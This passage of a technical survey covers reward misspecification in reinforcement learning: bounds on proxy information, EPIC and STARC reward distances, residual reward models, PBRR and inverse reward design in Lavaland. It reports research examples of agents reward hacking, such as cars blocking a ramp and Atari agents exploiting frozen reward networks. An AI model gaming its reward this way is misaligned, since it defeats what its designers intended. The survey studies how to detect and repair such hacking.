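Their first theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information $I$ about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left(V\log_2\frac{V}{q} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the lower reference level plus half its standard deviation. For each outcome, there is a highest probability with which the agent could bring it about in a given environment. Averaging this probability over the possible environments gives one number per outcome, and $p$ is the largest of these numbers. The factor $1/p$ arises because the agent needs a list of safe outcomes long enough to include one it can reach.

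With $V = 0.5$ and $q = 0.001$, the bracket is about 4 bits. If each outcome is reachable only one time in a billion, the proxy must contain 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is more than anyone could write by hand, but a data set can easily be that large. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers, with terabytes perhaps needed to specify one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes perhaps needed in the list. But terabytes would describe one outcome in full, whereas the bracket grows with the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which is far smaller if safe outcomes are common.

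The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about an almost identical one. The second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes that share a reward, and $p$ becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance is still tiny, but their argument assumes that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. Suppose one group contained every outcome in which the power stays on and nobody gets hurt. A capable agent could nearly always reach some member of it, so $p$ would be close to 1 and the minimum would drop to about 4 bits. The strength of the result therefore depends on whether the designer's preferences sort outcomes into a few broad groups or a vast number of narrow ones.

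A third theorem concerns agents with limited capability. However little information the designer can supply, some combination of a proxy and a limit on optimisation does better than the fallen robot, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The limit is a KL penalty for moving away from those policies, so the result is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. The theorem proves that a suitable limit exists but gives no method for finding it. None of the theorems covers a designer who keeps correcting the reward while the agent acts, which Marklund and colleagues suggest as one way to reduce the risk.

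### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Checking a reward by training an agent and watching it takes a lot of computation and is unreliable. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user likes state A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least. A good reward can also look bad because training failed.

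Gleave and colleagues propose comparing the two functions directly with a distance called EPIC, which takes two steps.

1. Remove any potential-based shaping by putting both rewards into a standard form.
2. Measure how well the standard forms correlate over a chosen set of transitions. If the correlation is $\rho$, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 to 1.

For the first step, let $m(s)$ be the average reward for a step from state $s$, taken over all actions and next states, and let $M$ be the average of $m$ over all states. When the reward doesn't depend on the action, the standard form is

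$$C(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma M$$

Suppose the box from the robot-arm task is either on or off its target, all transitions count equally, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for each step that ends with the box on the target. A second reward adds shaping with a potential of 5 for "on" and 0 for "off". A third pays 1 whenever the box moves onto or off the target. Each cell gives the original reward and then its standard form:

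| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Reward for moving on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off to off | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → −0.5 |
| Off to on | 1 → 0.5 | 5.5 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.5 |
| On to off | 0 → −0.5 | −5 → −0.5 | 1 → 0.5 |
| On to on | 1 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 → −0.5 |

For example, the shaped reward averages 2.75 for steps from "off", −2.25 for steps from "on" and 0.25 overall. The second entry in its column is therefore 5.5 + 0.9 × (−2.25) − 2.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.5. The first two columns end up identical, so their distance is 0. The third is uncorrelated with the true reward, so its distance is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. An agent trained on the third reward would push the box on and off the target forever. Reversing the sign of the true reward would give a distance of 1.

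A small distance limits regret, even in environments with different dynamics. If $D$ is the EPIC distance and $\lVert R\rVert$ the size of the true reward, the regret from following the other reward's best policy is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

$K$ measures how well the chosen transitions cover what the two best policies do. If one of these policies makes a transition 50 times as often as it appears in the chosen set, $K$ is at least 50. The bound is very loose. In the box example with two actions, $K$ could be 8. Regret can't exceed 10 in that example, so the bound is useful only for distances below about 0.01.

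EPIC's independence from the environment also causes problems, because EPIC evaluates rewards even on transitions that can't happen, such as a box jumping across the room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward is unreliable on these transitions because it was never trained on them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when only a few transitions are available.

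Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that use the environment's transition probabilities. One version works like this:

1. Fix any policy, such as acting at random. For each action in each state, compute how much more or less it returns than the policy usually gets from that state. This removes both shaping and redistribution over next states, two of the changes that demonstrations can't detect.
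2. Divide the resulting list of numbers by its length as a vector, which removes the scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two lists and halve it, so that it lies between 0 and 1.

In the door example, the distance between the true and shaped rewards depends on whether the door works. While it works, "short" returns 1 and "long" returns 0.9 under both rewards. A random policy averages 0.95 from the start, so step 1 gives 0.05 and −0.05 for both rewards, and the distance is 0. If the door jams, the true reward gives 0.09 for "short" and −0.09 for "long", while the stored shaped reward gives −4 and 4. After scaling, these are exact opposites, so the distance is 1. A designer who plans to use a recovered reward in a new environment should therefore compute the distance in that environment.

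The link between distance and regret is simple. Suppose two rewards never give any policy returns that are more than $\delta$ apart. If the proxy prefers $\pi_2$ to $\pi_1$, then the true return of $\pi_2$ can be lower by at most $2\delta$, because each policy's return can be off by $\delta$ in the unhelpful direction. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives its regret bound along these lines. For a STARC distance $d$, the loss is at most

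$$U\cdot\Big(\max_\pi J_{r^*}(\pi) - \min_\pi J_{r^*}(\pi)\Big)\cdot d$$

for some constant $U$. There is also a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, on the worst loss that can occur. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. The theorems don't promise that $U$ is small, however.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The distance between two rewards had a correlation with actual regret of 0.778 when measured with EPIC and 0.856 when measured with a comparable version of STARC. Distances are harder to measure in larger environments, because the designer has to estimate them from samples. On a simulated robot arm, the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still put the four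 test rewards, including the shaped copy, in the expected order of distance from the true reward, so they were more useful for ranking candidates than for guaranteeing that one was safe.

### Checks that don't need the true reward

EPIC and STARC compare a prior reward with another reward, but Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards from different methods or data sets and looking for clusters, because several methods are more likely to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one. A designer could compare a best guess with a recovered reward in the same way. A large distance would show that at least one of them is wrong. A small distance is weaker evidence that both are right, because they may omit the same thing. For example, the engineer may have forgotten the mug, and the demonstrations may have taken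 place on an empty table.

The trajectory alignment coefficient, the agreement score that Muslimani and colleagues tested on Lunar Lander, needs only people's choices between pairs of runs, but it depends heavily on which pairs they see. Suppose a designer uses 15 pairs of ordinary runs to check average speed as a traffic reward, and people agree with it every time. The score is 1. If the designer adds one pair in which a run with a blocked ramp gets the higher return but people prefer the other run, the score falls only to (15 − 1)/16 = 0.875. This still looks excellent, although an agent optimising this reward would block the ramp. Designers should therefore read the individual disagreements as well as the score.

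Accuracy on held-out data has the same weakness. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues note that it guarantees a good reward only on the distribution the data came from, and optimisation changes that distribution. Suppose a learned reward is exactly right except on one transition in 10,000, where it is too high by 10. Its average error is 0.001, which would look excellent on a held-out test. But a policy that repeats that transition at every step collects 10 undeserved points each time. In Gleave and colleagues' bound, $K$ is 10,000 for this policy, and multiplying it by the average error gives 10. Low error therefore ensures low regret only if it is still low after being multiplied by $K$, which is larger when the data cover the optimised policy's behaviour poorly.

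These are the requirements of each check:

| Check | Does it need the true reward? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance | Yes, or another reward for comparison | A set of transitions |
| STARC distance | Yes, or another reward for comparison | The environment, or samples from it |
| Correlation under a base policy | Yes, or people's scores for sampled situations | A base policy |
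| Trajectory alignment coefficient | No | People's choices between pairs of runs |
| Accuracy on held-out labels | No | People's labels |
| Return of a crash compared with staying parked | No | A judgement nearly everyone shares |

None of these checks searches for ways to exploit the reward, so they cover the blocked ramp only if someone thinks of it or it turns up in the sample. Training searches for such behaviour, so a trial agent in a simulator can produce runs that nobody would have thought to include. A designer can then add those runs to the pairs that people compare.

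## Which kind of prior reward works better when preferences then correct it?

People's choices between pairs of runs can expose a flaw in a prior reward, and a learner can also use them as preference labels to correct it. With enough labels, a prior's errors may matter less than the head start it gives, so the most useful prior may not be the one closest to the true reward.

### A fixed prior and a learned correction

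In the residual reward models that Cao and colleagues first described in July 2025, the learned correction to the fixed prior reward $r^0$ is a neural network, $r'$:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

The network receives the value of the prior reward as an input, so it can learn, for example, to cancel half of it. In the simulated arm experiments, the agent trained on $\hat r$, and after every 5,000 steps a labeller compared 50 pairs of 50-step clips. Training then adjusted $r'$ so that the clips' total $\hat r$ predicted the labels under the Bradley–Terry model.

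The penalty $(r')^2/2\sigma^2$ follows from the Gaussian distribution centred on the prior, because the residual $r'$ equals $r - r^0$. It grows with the square of the correction, so training makes a large correction only if doing so improves the predictions a lot.

Suppose the prior puts step A ahead of step B by 1, but people who compare the two pick B 80% of the time. The labels alone would put B ahead by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. With the penalty, the result depends on $\sigma$ and on the number of labels:

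| Trust in the prior | 10 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Low ($\sigma = 1$) | B ahead by 0.88 | B ahead by 1.32 |
| High ($\sigma = 0.2$) | A ahead by 0.64 | B ahead by 0.47 |

With high trust, ten labels aren't enough to reverse the order, but a hundred are.

In practice, Cao and colleagues replace the squared penalty, which only discourages large corrections, with a bound that makes them impossible. They pass the network's output through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. The residual can raise one step's reward by at most 1 and lower another's by at most 1, so it can't reverse the order of two steps whose prior rewards are more than 2 apart.

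In the paper's toy car example, the prior reward is 10 for being near the goal, −1 for coming too close to an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The correction can change each reward by at most 1, so a step near the goal is always worth at least 9 and any other step at most 1. No number of labels could teach this model that a car that has just run someone over near the goal is doing worse than one still on its way. Dividing the prior by 10 fixes this without changing which policy it favours. A step near the goal can then be worth between 0 and 2, and a step on the open road between −1 and 1. But if the designer shrinks the prior too far, the untrained network's output outweighs it and its guidance is lost.

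### Written and recovered priors side by side

Cao and colleagues tested the same learner with prior rewards they wrote by hand, rewards GPT-5 wrote, and rewards they recovered with AIRL, the adversarial method. They built the learner on PEBBLE, a standard algorithm for learning from preference labels, and ran each version with ten random seeds. A script labelled the comparisons, up to 5,000 for pressing a button, opening a door or unlocking a door, and up to 10,000 for sweeping a puck into a hole. The limit was 1,000 comparisons for simulated four-legged walking robots and 500 for two-legged ones.

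On the arm tasks, from the Meta-World benchmark, GPT-5's rewards did best and the recovered rewards did worst. All three kinds did better than PEBBLE alone, which has no prior. On the walking tasks, GPT-5's rewards did worse than a handwritten one because they encouraged standing still.

The recovered reward fell furthest behind the written ones when the script gave wrong answers. In a test on the button task, the script reversed 10% of its labels, and the researchers used a different preference-learning algorithm, MRN. Success rates were 98.8% and 91.3% with the two written priors, 46.5% with the recovered prior, and 16.0% with no prior.

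Wrong labels do so much damage because the Bradley–Terry loss reacts most strongly to labels the model rates as unlikely. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, a wrong label shifts the estimate 99 times as much as a right one. When 10% of labels are wrong, the two influences balance once the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%. At that point, the predicted reward totals of the two clips differ by only $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, even if one clip is far better than the other. A good written prior still guides the agent in roughly the right direction.

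Mistakes on close calls are less harmful. In an earlier version of the experiment, the script chose between clips with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model, so it rarely got easy comparisons wrong. Without a prior, the agent's success rate averaged 75% over training with these labels and 18% when the script reversed 10% of all labels.

### The choice of handwritten reward matters too

"Handwritten" covers good guesses and bad ones. The earlier version of the paper tested several, with five seeds each. One rewarded the arm for bringing its gripper close to the object, one for bringing the object close to the target, and one added these two rewards together. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over the whole of training, so that an agent that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same level later:

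| Prior reward | Button | Sweep | Window | Unlock | Open door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 28.2 | 84.4 | 73.7 | 64.9 | 64.4 |
| Object to target | 75.7 | 32.3 | 89.8 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Gripper to object | 86.6 | 48.8 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 76.3 |
| Sum of both | 88.1 | 48.8 | 87.9 | 76.3 | 82.9 | 76.8 |
| Recovered by AIRL | 74.4 | 40.8 | 86.4 | 79.4 | 74.8 | 71.2 |
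| True reward, no labels | 91.4 | 79.8 | 92.0 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 89.0 |

On average, the recovered reward did slightly better than the object-to-target reward and worse than the other two, but on the unlocking task it had the highest average of any prior. Most of these averages have a margin of error of 5 to 8 points, so only the larger differences mean much.

The gripper-to-object reward leaves out the goal of the task, yet it helped nearly as much as the sum. The object-to-target reward stays the same until the arm moves the object, so the arm can't learn from it at first. Cao and colleagues conclude that a prior should reward whatever the agent has to do first. The agent can learn the rest from labels, since a person who sees an arm holding a puck can easily judge whether it then moves the puck the right way.

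This also suggests why a recovered reward may be a poor starting point. An untrained arm spends most of its time far from the demonstrated path, where a recovered reward is least reliable.

With fewer labels, the recovered prior could be worse than none. These are the final success rates on the button task in the earlier version:

| Labels | No prior | Gripper to object | Recovered by AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
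| 5,000 | 93.6% | 99.0% | 71.3% |
| 2,000 | 85.3% | 98.0% | 76.3% |
| 1,000 | 59.0% | 96.0% | 45.6% |

On the sweeping task, however, the recovered reward helped. With 5,000 labels, success was 38% without a prior, 79% with the recovered reward and 94% with the gripper-to-object reward. So a recovered prior can save many labels on a hard task but hinder learning on an easy one.

The result with wrong labels also varied between tests. When the researchers reversed 10% of the labels in the earlier version, which used PEBBLE, the average success rate over training was about 34% with either the recovered reward or the gripper-to-object reward. Written priors had a large advantage only in the later test with MRN.

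### How fair was the comparison?

Cao and colleagues used unusually good demonstrations, recording 50 runs for each arm task from an agent trained on the true reward. The agent made no errors from false beliefs or trouble with the controls, so the recovered rewards avoided most of the errors that come from a wrong model of a person. Their poor results are therefore more surprising. But the agent always took the action it rated best, so its 50 runs covered few situations. A person's mistakes and recoveries would have covered more, although they would have been harder to interpret.

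The recovered rewards had another advantage. The researchers trained AIRL for a million steps and kept a reward from a point when the success rate in evaluation was 100%. AIRL trains a policy together with its reward, so a designer at that point would presumably already have an agent that could do the task. The designer would need the residual model only to get something the demonstrations didn't show.

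GPT-5's rewards had advantages too. Each was the best of five candidates, and Meta-World is a public benchmark, so its reward code may have been in GPT-5's training data. A designer with an unfamiliar task wouldn't have the second advantage.

The script, which had access to the exact true reward, produced most of the labels. In one experiment, five volunteers answered the questions, but the screen showed them each clip's total reward for use in close cases. In comparisons like those the paper illustrates, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They evidently didn't just follow the numbers, but showing the totals makes it hard to tell how well the method would work with people who see only the video.

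When the robot had only camera images, much of the recovered prior's apparent advantage came from an image-processing network that AIRL had trained. In the earlier version of the comparison, only the agent with the recovered prior had this network. Its success on the sweeping task, averaged over training, was 66%, compared with 45% and 40% for agents with two handwritten priors and 2% for the agent without a prior. When the researchers gave the network to the other agents too, those with the handwritten and GPT-5 priors overtook the agent with the recovered prior, although it still learned faster. The network didn't help the agent without a prior much, particularly on the sweeping task.

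Here the sweeping task also needed 500 demonstration runs, ten times as many as the version in which the agent knew the objects' positions.

### How much can labels correct?

A prior that fails on its own can work once preference labels correct it. On the unlocking task, agents with only a prior reward succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the residual raised this to 100%. The difference was larger on the two tasks with camera images, where agents with only a handwritten or GPT-5 prior almost never succeeded because neither kind of prior could use the object's current position. With the residual, they solved both tasks. On some other arm tasks, a handwritten reward was good enough to learn from without correction, and the labels added little.

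The researchers also reversed the sign of a handwritten prior so it penalised progress. An agent trained on this reward alone learned nothing useful, but an agent with a residual still reached 100% success. The reversed prior dominated the total reward for about the first 30,000 steps. By 50,000 steps, the corrected reward agreed with nearly all the labels.

A reversed prior still contains information. When it lowers the reward for approaching the object, the clip with the lower prior reward is consistently labelled as better, and the network can learn this simple rule because the prior is one of its inputs. For example, if the reversed prior is −0.3, a residual of 0.6 brings the total to 0.3. A constant prior would give the network no such pattern. On the unlocking task, however, the agent learned more slowly with the reversed prior than PEBBLE did with no prior.

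Cao and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm. They trained the policies in simulation and then used them on the arm without further training. The earlier version reports these success rates, from three training runs and 20 attempts for each:

| Task and training steps | No prior | Handwritten prior |
|---|---|---|
| Push a cube, 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Push a cube, 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
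| Pick up and carry, 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick up and carry, 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

The prior was decisive when the arm had to pick up the cube, and mostly saved time when it only had to push. These tests compare a handwritten prior with no prior, so they can't show whether handwritten priors work better than those recovered from demonstrations. The prior, the negative distance between gripper and cube, was also very close to the true reward, which included a term for that distance. A designer can't count on guessing part of the true reward so exactly.

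### Demonstrations first, then preferences

The older alternative to a residual model is to keep training the recovered reward network itself on preference labels. When Cao and colleagues tried this on the button task, the success rate was 20%, compared with 100% for a residual model built on the same recovered reward.

They traced the failure to the network's switch from demonstrations to labels after 400,000 steps. The gradient, which determines how far each update moves the network's weights, fell almost to zero, and the reward stopped changing. They attributed this to the two loss functions, whose gradients differ in size and direction. A residual model avoids the switch because the network that learns from labels starts untrained and uses only one loss.

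A change of loss doesn't by itself explain why the gradient vanished, though. The network's outputs may have been pushed to the flat ends of a function like tanh, where even a large error hardly changes the weights. At an input of 5, the slope of tanh is only 0.0002. If this was the problem, rescaling the network's outputs before the switch might have solved it. The experiment covered one task and one way of fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

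The best-known methods that combine demonstrations and preferences don't make this switch. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used demonstrations to train the policy, which began by imitating an expert player, while a separate network learned the reward from comparisons. In some experiments they also paired clips of the expert with clips of the agent early in training and automatically labelled the expert's as better. They added those pairs to the same data set as the other labels, so the reward network had one loss throughout.

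They tested this on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where a beginner almost never scores by accident, agents without demonstrations made no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

Poor demonstrations hurt performance. The agents did better without demonstrations in *Enduro*, a racing game at which the expert was relatively weak. In *Breakout*, the expert never used the best strategy of digging a tunnel to send the ball behind the bricks. Automatically labelling the expert's clips as better made the agent worse.

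Ibarz and colleagues also show why labelling needs to continue during training. They froze reward networks from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. When labelling continued, people or the script could mark such behaviour as bad as soon as it appeared, and the researchers saw no lasting reward hacking.

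Human labels weren't always better than the script's. Annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This sometimes created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated a useless movement because the learned reward there was high. The annotators were trying to help the agent learn, as were the designers who shaped their rewards in Hungry Thirsty.

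### Keeping the uncertainty from the demonstrations

Another way to combine the two kinds of data avoids networks altogether. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They use the demonstrations to form a distribution over the weights $w$. If $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the features added up along a demonstration $\xi$, and every weight vector of length at most 1 is equally likely at the start, then

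$$P(w \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{\xi} w \cdot \Phi(\xi)\Big)$$

where $\beta$ expresses how much to trust the demonstrator. Each preference label then updates the same distribution by Bayes' rule.

Suppose two equally likely weight vectors remain, one that protects the mug on the table and one that ignores it. The demonstration scores 2 under the first and 1 under the second, and the designer sets $\beta$ to 0.5 because the controls are awkward. The odds in favour of protecting the mug become $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65 to 1. The robot then shows two runs, and the person picks the careful one. If the careful run is better by 2 under the mug-protecting weights and worse by 2 under the others, this choice is 7.4 times as likely under the first. Multiplying 1.65 by 7.4 combines the evidence from the demonstration and the choice, giving odds of 12.2 to 1, or a probability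 of about 92%.

In one study, 15 people each spent about half an hour teaching a real robot arm to reach for an object. They rated the arm's behavior as closer to what they wanted than that of a robot trained by IRL alone, and they preferred the combined method.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that the robot gains the most information by collecting demonstrations before asking preference questions. In their model, people demonstrate the same way whatever the robot already knows, so waiting doesn't make a demonstration more useful. But the robot can choose better questions once demonstrations have narrowed down the possible reward functions. A choice between two runs provides at most one bit of information, so asking questions is an inefficient way to learn what a demonstration would have shown.

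The questions also have to be answerable. If an autonomous car is unsure whether to merge at 20 or 30 mph, asking a person to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph would divide the possibilities in half, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues therefore choose informative questions that the person is likely to answer with confidence.

Preferences can also correct for a difference between how people act and how they want the learner to act, which better demonstrations can't. Both papers cite a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they drove themselves. An IRL algorithm could recover their driving style perfectly and still not learn the style they wanted from the car.

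These methods support recovered rewards more strongly than the fine-tuning experiment counts against them. But the methods depend on a short list of good features, which the AIRL priors did not need.

### Repairing a reward that agents exploit

The arm tasks mostly test incomplete priors that still give the agent a useful start. Other priors teach the agent a behaviour that it must later unlearn, as when the cars raised the average speed by blocking a ramp.

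*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method for such cases, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). Like a residual reward model, PBRR adds a learned correction $g$ to a fixed handwritten reward, but the two methods choose different runs for people to compare and learn differently from the answers.

With a residual model, both clips that a person compares come from the agent's own recent behaviour. If the agent has settled on blocking the ramp, both clips may show a blocked ramp, and the person's answer reveals little about merging. In PBRR, people compare a run by the current agent with one by a reference policy, such as one trained to imitate a few human drivers. The reference policy doesn't need to be good, as long as it behaves differently enough from the agent to show what is wrong.

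Suppose the blocking run has an average speed of 23.8 m/s and the reference run 22 m/s, and a person prefers the reference run. The correction could restore the right order by raising the reward of the reference run or by lowering that of the blocking run. An ordinary preference loss allows either. But the reference driver also makes mistakes, and raising the reward for the whole run would reward those mistakes too. PBRR therefore adds two penalties to the preference loss:

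$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \,\overline{\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big]} + \lambda_2 \,\overline{g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2}$$

The bars stand for averages, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a run. The $\lambda_1$ penalty applies to pairs that the original reward ranked correctly, and keeps the correction small on both runs. The $\lambda_2$ penalty applies to pairs it ranked wrongly, and keeps the correction small only on the preferred run, so most of the change falls on the other one. This suits rewards that are too high for bad behaviour, which the researchers believe is the usual cause of reward hacking. Both penalties shrink during training, so the labels can eventually override this assumption.

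PBRR matched or beat every other method, including a residual reward model, in tests on highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the tomato gridworld, with three seeds each. The residual model often failed to find a useful correction even with many labels, because the handwritten reward didn't guide the agent to behaviour worth comparing. Giving the residual model PBRR's loss closed the gap only in traffic, so the choice of runs mattered as well. PBRR still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was an untrained network.

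They also prove that, under certain conditions, once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. If it were worse, comparisons between the two would reveal this, and a reward fitted to those comparisons would lead to a different policy. The proof requires error-free labels for every possible pair of runs, from someone who judges how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour. In the experiments, a script instead gave noisy labels based on the total true reward. It compared whole runs, which a person would find much harder than comparing clips of a few seconds, since an insulin run lasts 5,760 steps.

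The residual model succeeded with the robot arm because optimising the prior took the agent closer to the goal, where the next labels were more informative. It failed on these tasks because optimising the prior had the wrong effect, in traffic taking the agent to the blocked ramp. PBRR's experiments used only handwritten rewards, but a recovered reward would cause the same problem if it led the agent into a loophole. The demonstrator's recorded runs could then serve as the reference.

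## How can a learner use a prior reward it does not fully trust?

Residual reward models and PBRR correct a prior reward only after people have compared some of the agent's runs. Until then, the agent optimises the prior reward with all its errors. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not for a robot that may drive into lava on its first trip. A more cautious learner works out in advance which parts of the prior reward it can trust, which requires replacing the single reward with a distribution over rewards.

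### A written reward as evidence

Alice, the engineer from the lava example, left lava out of her reward and tested it in a yard without any, where the robot did what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it makes the robot score higher on the true reward in the environment where she tests it. They call the resulting method inverse reward design (IRD) because it works backwards from the designer's written reward to the true one.

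Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the true weights and $\tilde M$ the training environment. When the robot optimises $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, it accumulates the features $\tilde\phi$ on average. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto e^{\beta\, w^*\cdot\,\tilde\phi}$$

where $\beta$ expresses how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w^*\cdot\,\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\;P(w^*)$$

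$\tilde Z(w^*)$ is the total of the numerator over all the rewards Alice could have written. Dividing by it makes a set of true weights more probable only if Alice's reward does well by those weights compared with the alternatives. Without this division, the method would favour true weights that give every run a high reward.

In the training yard, the robot can cross four cells of grass or go round on eight cells of dirt. Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one that sends the robot across and one that sends it round, and she wrote the second. With $\beta = 0.5$, two hypotheses about the true weights give these predictions:

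| True weights | Return for going round | Return for crossing | Chance that Alice writes "go round" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt −1, grass −4 | −8 | −16 | 98% |
| Dirt −1, grass −1 | −8 | −4 | 12% |

If both hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the first now has a probability of 89%. Alice's reward is good evidence about grass.

Now suppose the true weight on lava is equally likely to be −10 or +10, whatever the other weights are. A robot that has never seen lava can't rule out that it is valuable. Neither route contains lava, so the returns in the table and the chance that Alice writes her reward are the same in both cases. The probabilities for lava therefore stay at 50% each. More testing in this yard wouldn't change them, because every reward she could write leads to a run without lava, and the lava weight drops out of both $\tilde\phi$ and $\tilde Z$.

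IRD treats a deliberate penalty the same way. If Alice had thought of lava and given it −100 but still tested only in the lava-free yard, IRD would disregard the −100, because it doesn't change what the robot does there. IRD therefore loses the advantage that written rewards have for rare events. For the penalty to have an effect, Alice would have to add lava to the test yard or build her concern into the initial distribution.

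### Acting on the distribution

In the new yard, the short route crosses four cells of lava and the long route crosses eight cells of dirt. The average lava weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward scores the short route at 0 and the long route at −8, and drives into the lava as before. Maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, so it ignores their spread.

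Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights $w_i$ from the posterior and choose the run $\xi$ with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{i}\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

The worst case for the lava is now −40, so the robot takes the detour.

The learner can apply the minimum to a whole run, as in the formula, or separately to each step. Applying it to each step was much more reliable, because the sample then needs only one set of weights that makes lava bad and another that makes some other terrain bad. The whole-run version needs a single set of weights that makes all of these terrains bad at once.

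The other detail is which behavior counts as zero reward, because this can change the robot's choice. Suppose there are two actions, and the first is better by 10 under one sampled reward and worse by 1 under the other. If the second action counts as 0, the first has a worst case of −1 and the robot chooses the second. If the first action counts as 0, the second has a worst case of −10 and the robot chooses the first. The best results came from assigning zero reward to the average features of the training run, so that the robot falls back on what it did in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this worked because their test maps resembled the training map.

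### Imagined demonstrations

$\tilde Z$ is expensive to compute, because the algorithm has to plan with every reward that Alice might have written. One approximation uses only a random sample of those rewards. Another replaces them with all the runs that the robot could make in the training environment:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int_\xi e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\xi)}\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

The posterior is then the same as maximum entropy IRL would give for $\beta$ demonstrations, each with the features $\tilde\phi$. In practice, the robot optimises Alice's reward in the training yard, records its own behaviour there, and runs IRL as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times. The value of $\beta$ is larger when the robot trusts Alice more as a designer.

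So a written reward and a demonstration provide the same kind of evidence, namely an example of good behaviour in one environment. IRD therefore has the ambiguities of IRL too. In the jammed-door example, the true and shaped rewards lead to the same behaviour while the door works, so IRD couldn't determine from a designer's reward which of the two she meant.

The sources still differ in what can go wrong. A false belief like the commuter's can distort demonstrations without affecting a written reward. A written reward misleads IRD if it did not produce good behaviour in the environment that IRD treats as the training environment. For example, many of the Hungry Thirsty rewards failed when food and water were far apart, so an algorithm that treated that layout as one the experts had tested would learn something false from those rewards. IRD therefore needs an accurate record of where the designer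 tested the reward, which few designers keep.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design (IRD) in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In a second version, which modelled reward hacking, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for the lava, while one that used IRD went to a target that registered as the target on both sensors.

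The harder versions had no lava feature. Instead, each terrain produced 50 noisy numbers, and the researchers fitted a linear reward to examples of dirt, grass and target cells. Lava produced an unfamiliar combination of numbers, so its score under this reward was more or less arbitrary. IRD with worst-case planning still avoided lava nearly as well as in the simple version, because many other rewards fitted the training behaviour equally well and some of them penalised lava.

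All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the reward used only these labels. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and inferring a reward that explained the training behaviour was also harder with IRD.

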